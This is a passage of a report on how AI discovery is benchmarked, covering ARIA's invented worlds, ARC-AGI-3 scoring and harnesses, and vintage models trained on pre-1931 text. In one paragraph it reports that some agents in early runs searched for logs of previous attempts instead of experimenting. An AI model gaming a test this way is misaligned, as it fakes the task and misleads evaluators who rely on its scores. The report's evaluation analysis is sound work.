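| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

The last three worlds contained rules that no model found, though scores had risen considerably over the previous six months. These scores are good evidence that models inferred some rules, because a model can't retrieve the rules of a world that ARIA invented and kept private. It is less clear how much those rules differ from familiar ones, because ARIA withholds them to keep them out of training data. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a "new" law is an ordinary one with a changed exponent. ARIA also worries that worlds designed with a model's help might happen to suit models.

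The scoring is generous, since a model that finds a particular rule in a third of its runs has a 70% chance of finding it at least once in three runs. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) add in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, the fuller account of the test, that false rules are not penalized, so a model that states three true rules and two false ones scores the same as one that states only the three true ones. In early runs, some agents also looked for logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another so that agents could not retrieve old results.

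### Developers can use generators too

Developers can train on generated problems even more easily than on altered ones, because a generator can produce as many as they want. Anyone can download OMEGA's code, and Sun and colleagues warn that developers could fix many of the failures it reveals by adding targeted data, without making models better at reasoning in general. In their own experiment, training on 1,000 logic puzzles was enough for a large gain. A developer can also generate the harder problems and the ones that combine skills, and once a model has trained on these, they are no longer out of distribution.

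A model can therefore score high on a public generator by interpolating, even when the problems are new. A low score is harder to dismiss because practice on the generator would usually have raised it. However, OMEGA's matrix task shows that practicing one method can hurt when a problem needs another. Evaluators can estimate the effect of practice by training an open model on the generator. If a thousand examples are enough for a high score, a similar score from a closed model is weak evidence of reasoning.

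Keeping the generator private helps more, but the protection weakens with use because every question sent to a commercial model passes through its developer's servers. An evaluator can slow this by holding back whole templates rather than single problems and by retiring used ones. Some benchmark designers instead build each environment by hand, so developers have no program for generating more like it.

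## Unfamiliar games without instructions, and how ARC-AGI-3 was solved

ARC-AGI-3, the most prominent benchmark built this way, consists of 135 small video games with no instructions or stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, released it in March 2026, when the best models scored under 1%. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were scoring above 97%. Better reasoning could explain the rise, but the software around the models also changed, and developers may have trained their models on similar games.

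### The puzzles that came before

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025), are collections of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles need longer chains of reasoning and take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry of 2024 reached 53.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry of 2025 reached 24%.

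Commercial reasoning models later solved most of both sets, but many of them could still hardly play ARC-AGI-3, as these scores from ARC Prize's *Results* page show.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
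| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The foundation believes that developers' training had come to cover the older puzzles, either deliberately or by accident. A developer can have a model write and solve millions of new puzzles, then train it on the reasoning that worked. The foundation's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The foundation gives models the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which color each number stands for. Yet in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's color code.

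The model had almost certainly trained on ARC material. But anyone can use the public puzzles, so the color code doesn't show that Google generated lookalikes in bulk. The foundation concluded that a benchmark's private items should differ in kind from its public ones, and designed ARC-AGI-3 that way.

### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. In the public game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one action turns a bucket, another applies paint, and the aim is to recreate a target shown at the top left.

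Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They relied on notions that nearly everyone has, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity, and characters that pursue goals. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

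The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with about ten people per game, and kept only games that at least two people had finished. Of the 135 it kept, 25 are public. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, so those games pass through the developers' servers. It uses the last 55, which are fully private, for a competition. According to the paper, the private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

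### Scoring by actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people playing the game for the first time. Reasoning between moves is free. For each level the model completes,

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 25, it scores (20/25)² = 0.64. Twice the baseline earns 0.25. At five times the baseline, which would earn 0.04, the foundation stops the run. It considers the loss negligible, although a model stopped on an early level also never gets to play the later ones.

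The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, where level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is a hypothetical game with five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 1.15 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 60 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

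The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 9.13/15, or 60.9%. It could not have scored more than 10/15, because the game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games. This calculation follows ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The paper's formula limits h/a to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but its text also gives the maximum as 115%.

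Squaring and weighting push the scores of weak models close to zero. A model that finished only the first of six levels in every game, taking three times as many actions as the baseline, would score (1/3)² × 1/21, or 0.5%. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of one game in nine and finished nothing else would get the same score. Progress from such low scores looks more sudden than it would in a count of completed levels.

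### Which human baseline

At launch, the baseline h was the action count of the second-best player on each level. In April 2026 the foundation changed this to the median player's count and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline changed because in at least one game a lucky early choice could decide who came second. The 0.26% score for frontier AI in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) was therefore calculated under the old rules. The revised paper, dated April 20, defines the baseline as the median and lists Claude Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%, so the new rules probably account for at least part of the difference. All the scores from the summer and fall use the median.

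The median covers only people who completed the level. When an even number of people complete it, the foundation takes the slower of the middle two. In sp80, a public game, two of 12 players finished the last level, so the baseline there is the slower of those two.

The foundation's statement that humans score 100% means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. In the foundation's records for the public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester scored 48%. A forum user, momom2, complained that the rules guarantee a high human score while penalizing anything below it. That is a fair criticism of the headline comparison, but no choice of baseline would have made the March models look good, because a model that scores 0.5% has finished very little beyond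 first levels.

### From under 1% to 100%

These are scores on the semi-private set.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
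| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The November scores probably come from runs with the provider adapter, because the results page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to Astra's score with the adapter. A model can also score 100% without matching people on every level, because earning 115% on some levels can make up for falling slightly short on another.

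TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge gain for eight weeks.

### What the model remembers between moves

With the standard harness, a model receives the latest frame and a record of earlier frames and its own written replies, but not the private reasoning that led to those replies. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest part. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the record holds at most about 40 frames.

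OpenAI argued in July that this had held its model back. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol worked out each game anew at every turn. OpenAI switched on two settings it already uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Compaction replaces old material with a summary instead of deleting it. With both settings on, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as many tokens.

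Those two scores are from the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private set with a different harness, so the comparison can't show which model was better.

Chollet responded that he rejected any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as the foundation reported them along with the cost. By September the foundation was running both versions. Its provider adapter uses whatever memory features a developer offers, which for OpenAI are the same two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, including these.

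| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory mattered far more than reasoning effort, since Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. This is odd if the adapter works mainly by preserving private reasoning, because with no reasoning effort there should be little to preserve. Compaction may account for most of the gain in that case, or the no-effort setting may not switch reasoning off completely. Neither OpenAI nor the foundation gives separate scores for compaction and preserved reasoning. The foundation's policy is to run each test once, so the dip at low effort could be chance.

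The foundation still considers the standard harness a fair test of a truly general system, because the model receives everything it needs and only has to write it down. The adapter is closer to how people took the test, since they could remember their earlier thinking. But the adapter doesn't explain the jump from Sol to Astra. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with much the same memory features, and Astra scored at least 96.7% with them on the semi-private games.

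More elaborate harnesses can help weaker models too. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harness that has the model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 played every public game, Claude Fable 5 replayed those on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and the better score counted. The final score was 98.98%, although Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private set a few weeks earlier.

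The figure is self-reported and covers only public games, which the harness's designers could study. The foundation had already seen that such results can mislead. A team at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but left it at 0% on a fifth. A harness can contain its designers' guesses about the games, and some of those guesses will be wrong for a new game.

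### How the play changed

In the spring of 2026, the foundation reviewed 160 replays of games played by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% on the semi-private set, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. It compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common failure was to observe something correctly without understanding the game as a whole. In the game cd82, Opus had noticed by its sixth step that one action turned the bucket and another applied paint, but it never worked out that it should aim the bucket first and then paint the target.

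The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 identified ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A model could also finish a level while misunderstanding the game. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the incorrect theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, so the theory no longer worked, but Opus kept acting on it and never recovered.

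Opus tended to settle early on a false theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but kept turning to others. In one game, GPT-5.5 recognized the mirror effect and then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong. We would expect this from a model that loses its reasoning after every move, so the harness may be partly responsible. The harness is a less likely explanation for Opus's errors, since Opus carried its false theory from one level to the next.

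Later models were better at describing what they saw. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in June, Opus 4.8 read the games as systems of objects instead of as pictures, but still pursued wrong subgoals. In July, Claude Opus 5 expressed some games as algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. It finished five public games that no model had finished before.

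GPT-6 Astra went furthest. In s5i5, a game with a rotating hub and arms that change length, it recorded the state as "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…" and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". It also listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. Its notes described the game's parts, how they interacted, and which moves to make in what order, whereas models in the spring had explained a game by naming another one.

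This notation is good evidence that Astra represented the rules explicitly, but weaker evidence that it invented anything. Coordinates, arrows, abbreviations and the notation's other ingredients are familiar from programmers' notes. The standard harness also encourages dense notes, because they are the main thing a model can carry forward, and the foundation chose the examples. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the notation as a vindication of his long campaign for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, but said the key question is how robust the ability is. An evaluator could test this by checking whether a model's notes correctly predict the effect of the next move, including in situations the model hasn't yet met.

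Astra did something like this when it could run code. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, it wrote small programs for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it observed. People took the test without such tools, so the foundation attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

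### Fewer actions than people

With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games.

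The low move counts rule out blind search. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning system scored 12.58% by learning which actions change the picture and trying as many of them as it could. Such a system could eventually finish a level, but it would waste many moves.

It is less clear whether Astra learns from less experience than people do. The testers received a $5 bonus for each game they finished and nothing extra for finishing it in few moves. Pressing a key to see what happens is often easier than thinking, so people may use more moves than they need. Astra had no limit on how long it could reason before each move, but this reasoning was expensive. Its best run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 per attempted game for the testers.

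### Whether developers trained on similar games

A model could also need few actions because, unlike the testers, it had practiced on hundreds of similar games and knew what such games tend to contain. As with the million made-up ciphers, it could then be interpolating between familiar games instead of inferring new rules.

The strongest evidence for this explanation concerns Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less there than on ARC-AGI-3, and it statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It couldn't yet have learned them by experimenting, so it must have guessed them from the puzzle's appearance and what it knew from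 training. On a game with a less usual combination of rules, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of that genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics doesn't test novelty and that one bad result may be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. We would expect this if practice and better reasoning both contributed.

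The Decoder adds that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public. However, the foundation had released three of the games in July 2025 for the preview competition, so developers could have started making similar games well before the full launch. They did have more reason to care about the benchmark after that launch.

In its paper, the foundation says it wants the official leaderboard to discount gains from direct targeting, including training on large numbers of generated lookalikes. It has few ways to do so. It gives every model the same prompt, keeps most of the games private, and forbids developers from retaining them. Under the ARC Prize testing policy, it may remove the results of anyone who targets the evaluation sets and bar them from future tests. The policy doesn't specify whether training on lookalikes counts as targeting, and the foundation would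 have trouble detecting it without access to a developer's training data.

It does compare scores on public and semi-private games to look for overfitting, but the comparison is hard to interpret. The paper says the public games are easier, but the policy says they are harder. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better. The check also stops working once a model scores close to 100% on both sets. It was designed to detect leaked games, and a model trained on lookalike games might do equally well on both sets.

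Practice on generated puzzles can help on private ones. The winning team in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition used it to reach 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters. The ARC-AGI-3 competition may provide clearer evidence, because its prizes go to open-source systems, so outsiders can see how the winners prepared their systems. Developers of closed models could help by disclosing whether they trained on generated games and, if so, how many.

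Practice is still unlikely to be the whole explanation. People designed the private games by hand to have mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones, so anyone generating lookalikes had to guess what the private games would contain. The spring models failed partly because they forced new games into familiar categories, and more familiarity alone wouldn't obviously fix that. Astra's notes show it tracking the specific parts of each game. Leading models probably became much better at inferring the rules of small, tidy worlds, but nobody outside the companies seems to know how much of the improvement depends on practice in similar ones. Results on other private games, in formats that developers had no reason to prepare for, would show how far the improvement extends.

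### After ARC-AGI-3

Pixel Magazine reported in *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) that Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It described Astra as a step change in ability but did not call it AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

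For its next benchmarks, the foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would be much harder to score than ARC-AGI-3, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find rules and a goal that a designer chose.

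## Training models on old text and asking for later discoveries

The history of science offers real problems whose answers are now known. A model trained only on text written before a discovery can't retrieve that discovery and has to infer it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

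The Einstein test is a stricter version of this idea. After developers hand over their system, a committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The testers explain the open problem as scientists of the time saw it, and try not to stress clues that seem important only in hindsight. The system can request experiments, and a team supplies the results of any that were possible at the time. To pass, the system must produce a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one.

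The cutoff date needs as much care as these controls. In 1907, Einstein published the founding idea of general relativity, that acceleration mimics gravity. A model trained on all the scientific literature up to 1911 could therefore finish the theory without having to come up with that idea itself. The Einstein test also specifies which problem to work on. Choosing that problem was an achievement in 1907, because Newton's theory of gravity fit nearly every measurement.

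### What models trained on old text can do

Researchers call models trained only on historical text "vintage" models. The largest documented so far is talkie, described by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a model with the same architecture and amount of computation on modern web text, to see how using old text affects performance.

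In April 2026 they reported that talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Scanning errors probably explain some of the rest. In a controlled experiment, models trained on old texts that conventional software had transcribed learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%.

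The most direct test of generalization used Python, a programming language from 1991. Levine and colleagues gave vintage and modern models of increasing scale the short tasks in HumanEval, with a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples. A task counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models solved far fewer tasks than the modern ones, though the share they solved rose slowly and steadily with scale. All of the vintage models' correct programs were either one simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example.

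The best of these successes was a shift cipher. The prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places forward, and the task was to write the function that undoes it. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the encoder turns position p into

(p + 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The letter w is at position 22, and 27 mod 26 is 1, so w becomes b. Talkie copied the function but changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign. Its version turns b back into w, because (1 − 5) mod 26 is 22.

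Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, since old books describe both ciphers and subtraction, and the model may have connected the word "decode" with reversing a step. But with 100 attempts, it could also have succeeded by luck. A model that copied the encoder and randomly flipped that sign in 3% of its copies would have about a 95% chance of solving the task at least once (1 − 0.97^100). An evaluator could check this by counting how often the model flips the sign when the prompt asks for something else, such as a function that shifts letters ten places forward.

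Two models by Michael Hla, who publishes as mhla, have cutoffs better suited to testing for discoveries in modern physics. GPT-1900 learned from text written before 1900. Its follow-up, described in *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905, the year Einstein published special relativity and proposed that light comes in packets of energy. Its data cover Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, which are among the main ingredients of those discoveries. The description gives no results on whether the model can combine them.

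If such a model did suggest that light comes in packets, an evaluator would need to know how much the prompt had hinted at the answer. Someone who knows the answer can easily choose the few experiments that point to it and leave out the hundreds that don't. A fair test would include the other experiments and count how many wrong theories the model proposed along with the right one.

### Looking for leaks

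A success would mean little if the training data contained later text. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932, and listed New Deal laws, some with the wrong dates. It also had some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used software to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Later text typically comes from modern books with the wrong date in the catalog and old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

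The Roosevelt leak was easy to notice because someone asked the right question. To look for leaks more systematically, researchers measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from different years. The lower the probability, the higher the "surprise", which is usually given in bits per byte. If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^−120, the surprise is 120 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues measured this for nearly 5,000 historical events. Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

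Events from different periods may also differ in how predictable their descriptions are, so the curve needs to be compared with a modern model's. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on several vintage models and on Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model. Surprise rose around the vintage models' cutoffs but stayed roughly flat for Llama, which suggests that the vintage models' training data did exclude most later text.

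Luo and colleagues also asked each model to explain 1,744 events and say when they happened. Under a lenient standard, they counted an answer as correct if it added true information to the description in the question. Under a strict standard, it also had to give the right year. These are the results for the versions tuned to answer questions. TypewriterLM is Luo and colleagues' own model.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, lenient |
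|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, 13 billion parameters | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, 7.2 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, 3.3 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures in the last column understate the leakage, because a model that recalls little from before its cutoff will also recall little of what leaked from after it. Talkie could explain only about half of the events from before its cutoff. If it recalled leaked events equally well, its 0.9% would mean that about 1.7% of the later events were in its data. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library catalog had dated by their first issue.

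Dating is even harder when books carry no publication year. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) tried to train a model on classical Chinese from before 1840, and at first dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This method assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. After redating the books, Liu tested the new model and a modern model on chronicles compiled after 1840, and divided the new model's surprise by the modern model's. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, while the same comparison between modern models showed almost no change.

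The repaired data still contained later material. Liu searched it for marker words that the cleaning software had not used and found, among other things, at least four whole books that were probably written after 1840. None of the tests on the model had revealed them. Surprise curves can therefore confirm that most later text is missing, but they can't rule out a single page that describes the discovery being tested. Before running a discovery test, evaluators should search the training data for the discovery's technical terms, its equations and the names of its discoverers.

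### Asking a modern model to forget

Telling a strong modern model to ignore everything after a certain date is much cheaper than training one on old text, but it is a weaker test because the later knowledge remains in the model and can still guide its answers. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, measured how well such instructions work on three older models. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether various historical events had ever occurred, and told it to answer as if its knowledge ended in or before the year of the event. It correctly answered "no" 72.0% of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5% of the time with their best prompt, which had it first restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts from before that date.

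The instruction worked less well when later knowledge affected the answer only indirectly. On questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o gave the answer appropriate to the cutoff 50.5% of the time. Telling it to think step by step cut this to 25.1%, perhaps because longer reasoning brought up more of the facts it was supposed to ignore. The best prompt reached 66.4%.

This kind of indirect knowledge can affect the result of a discovery test. A modern model prompted to reason like a physicist of 1904 could avoid the word "relativity" and still use the later insight that absolute time is the assumption to doubt. It would then reach the right theory in a way that looks like discovery, and its written reasoning might not show that later knowledge had helped.

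Evaluators can avoid this problem by using discoveries made after a modern model's real cutoff. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) did this with 30 neuroscience papers. The test software turned each paper into a map of subtopics, studies and results. A model proposed what to investigate and how, received the results of the matching study in the paper, and then drew conclusions. Four of five models from 2025 (GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did worse on papers published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, while the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did not.

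Cui sees this as evidence that the models were mostly interpolating, but leaves the cause open. Papers published after a cutoff may be harder, or may rely on other recent findings that the model lacks. A neuroscientist who had missed a year of journals might also do worse. The scoring is also a problem, because a model gets credit only for proposing the studies that the researchers actually ran. Having read the paper helps with that, and a model that hasn't read it could propose an equally good study and get no credit.

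The models' different cutoffs offer a way to separate these explanations. According to Cui's list, o3's cutoff was June 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was January 2025, so a paper from the fall of 2024 was new to o3 but possibly familiar to Gemini. If Gemini did better relative to o3 on such papers than on older ones, familiarity would be the likely reason, because both models would be working on the same papers. This comparison would need a larger set than the current thirty papers.

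### Arguments that models cannot make such leaps

Some researchers argue on theoretical grounds that language models are bound to fail such tests. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) gives the most detailed argument about general relativity. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction derives consequences from premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy grants that models are good at the first two, and that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915, but argues that it could not have come up with those assumptions.

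Zahavy argues that induction would not have been enough to discover general relativity, because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Deduction would not have been enough either, because it needs premises. Einstein got his key premise by imagining what a person would feel in a falling or accelerating room, and Zahavy concludes that a model without physical experience can't come up with such a premise.

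The premise about data is convincing for a system that only tries to fit measurements. But a system can also look for contradictions between theories, and Zahavy accepts that a model could notice the clash between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light. It could look for unexplained coincidences too. A body's inertial mass, mᵢ, determines how strongly it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass, m_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. If gravity has strength g, the body falls with acceleration

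a = (m_g/mᵢ) × g.

Everything falls equally fast only because gravitational mass and inertial mass are equal. By Einstein's time, experimenters had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory didn't explain it. In an accelerating elevator far from any planet, released objects also appear to fall equally fast, because the floor accelerates toward them all. This suggests gravity and acceleration are the same thing.

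A short program can simulate this elevator without feeling anything. The hard part is deciding that the coincidence matters, and Zahavy gives no strong reason why that should require a body. Zahavy says ARC puzzles already require the logical part of abduction, because a few examples are too little data for induction. Leading models now solve more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2. The argument therefore rests mostly on the claim about physical experience, and the main support for that claim is what Einstein said about his own thinking.

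Zahavy considers systems that search and check their work, such as AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score best. Zahavy objects that these systems need a score to improve, and nobody could have scored progress toward general relativity in 1907. This objection holds for systems that optimize a fixed measure, but it applies less clearly to a system that proposes its own theories and tests them for consistency with known physics. Zahavy also limits the proposed remedy, simulated physical experience, to the physical sciences, so the new theorems that AI proved in 2026 don't show whether Zahavy is right.

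Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) make a broader claim in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They argue that a model can't reliably do a task if the answer lies outside the convex hull of its training data, if the task needs causal reasoning that the data's statistical patterns don't contain, or if the task concerns anything later than the data. The first condition is far too broad, because Balestriero and colleagues found that networks do well on ordinary test images that lie outside the hull.

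Kimuya and colleagues also assume that a model can't plan or backtrack because it produces one token at a time. That describes a single pass through the network, but a reasoning model makes thousands of passes, and it can write down a plan, find a mistake and start again. If it has tools, it can also run a calculation whose result isn't in its training data.

In their experiment, a model wrote scripts to generate readings for a short circuit containing diodes, and they compared these with real measurements. The generated voltages and currents fit Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10^−17 ohms, while the real ones were off by about 6 × 10^−3. An error as small as the first is typical of computer rounding, so the script had evidently calculated one quantity from another without adding realistic sensor noise. This is a good reason not to accept invented data as measurements. But a scientist would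 find out how noisy a sensor is by measuring it, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can discover a law.

### How many discoveries the data allow

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more limited conclusion, that the training data restrict how often a model makes discoveries. It starts from a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings and 50 species appear exactly once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 50/1,000, or 5%. Likewise, the share of facts that appear only once in a training set indicates how much remains unseen.

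Earlier work used this estimate to explain why models make false statements. It assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Since nearly all possible statements are false, discovery would then be practically impossible for any learner, including a person. Uzunoglu and colleagues replace this assumption with a frontier of plausible candidates, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true. If we ignore errors from small samples and poorly calibrated probabilities, their result is

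α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ,

where D is the expected chance that a statement from the model is both new and true, μ is the share of facts seen once, and ρ is the fraction of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. If μ is 20%, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, then between 1% and 10% of the model's statements should be discoveries.

Researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, on a database of materials as it stood in November 2024, then asked them to name materials added between then and September 2025. The models recovered some of these exactly. They recovered more when a larger share of the training examples came from combinations of elements that appeared only once. This held even when the number of different combinations was fixed, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement.

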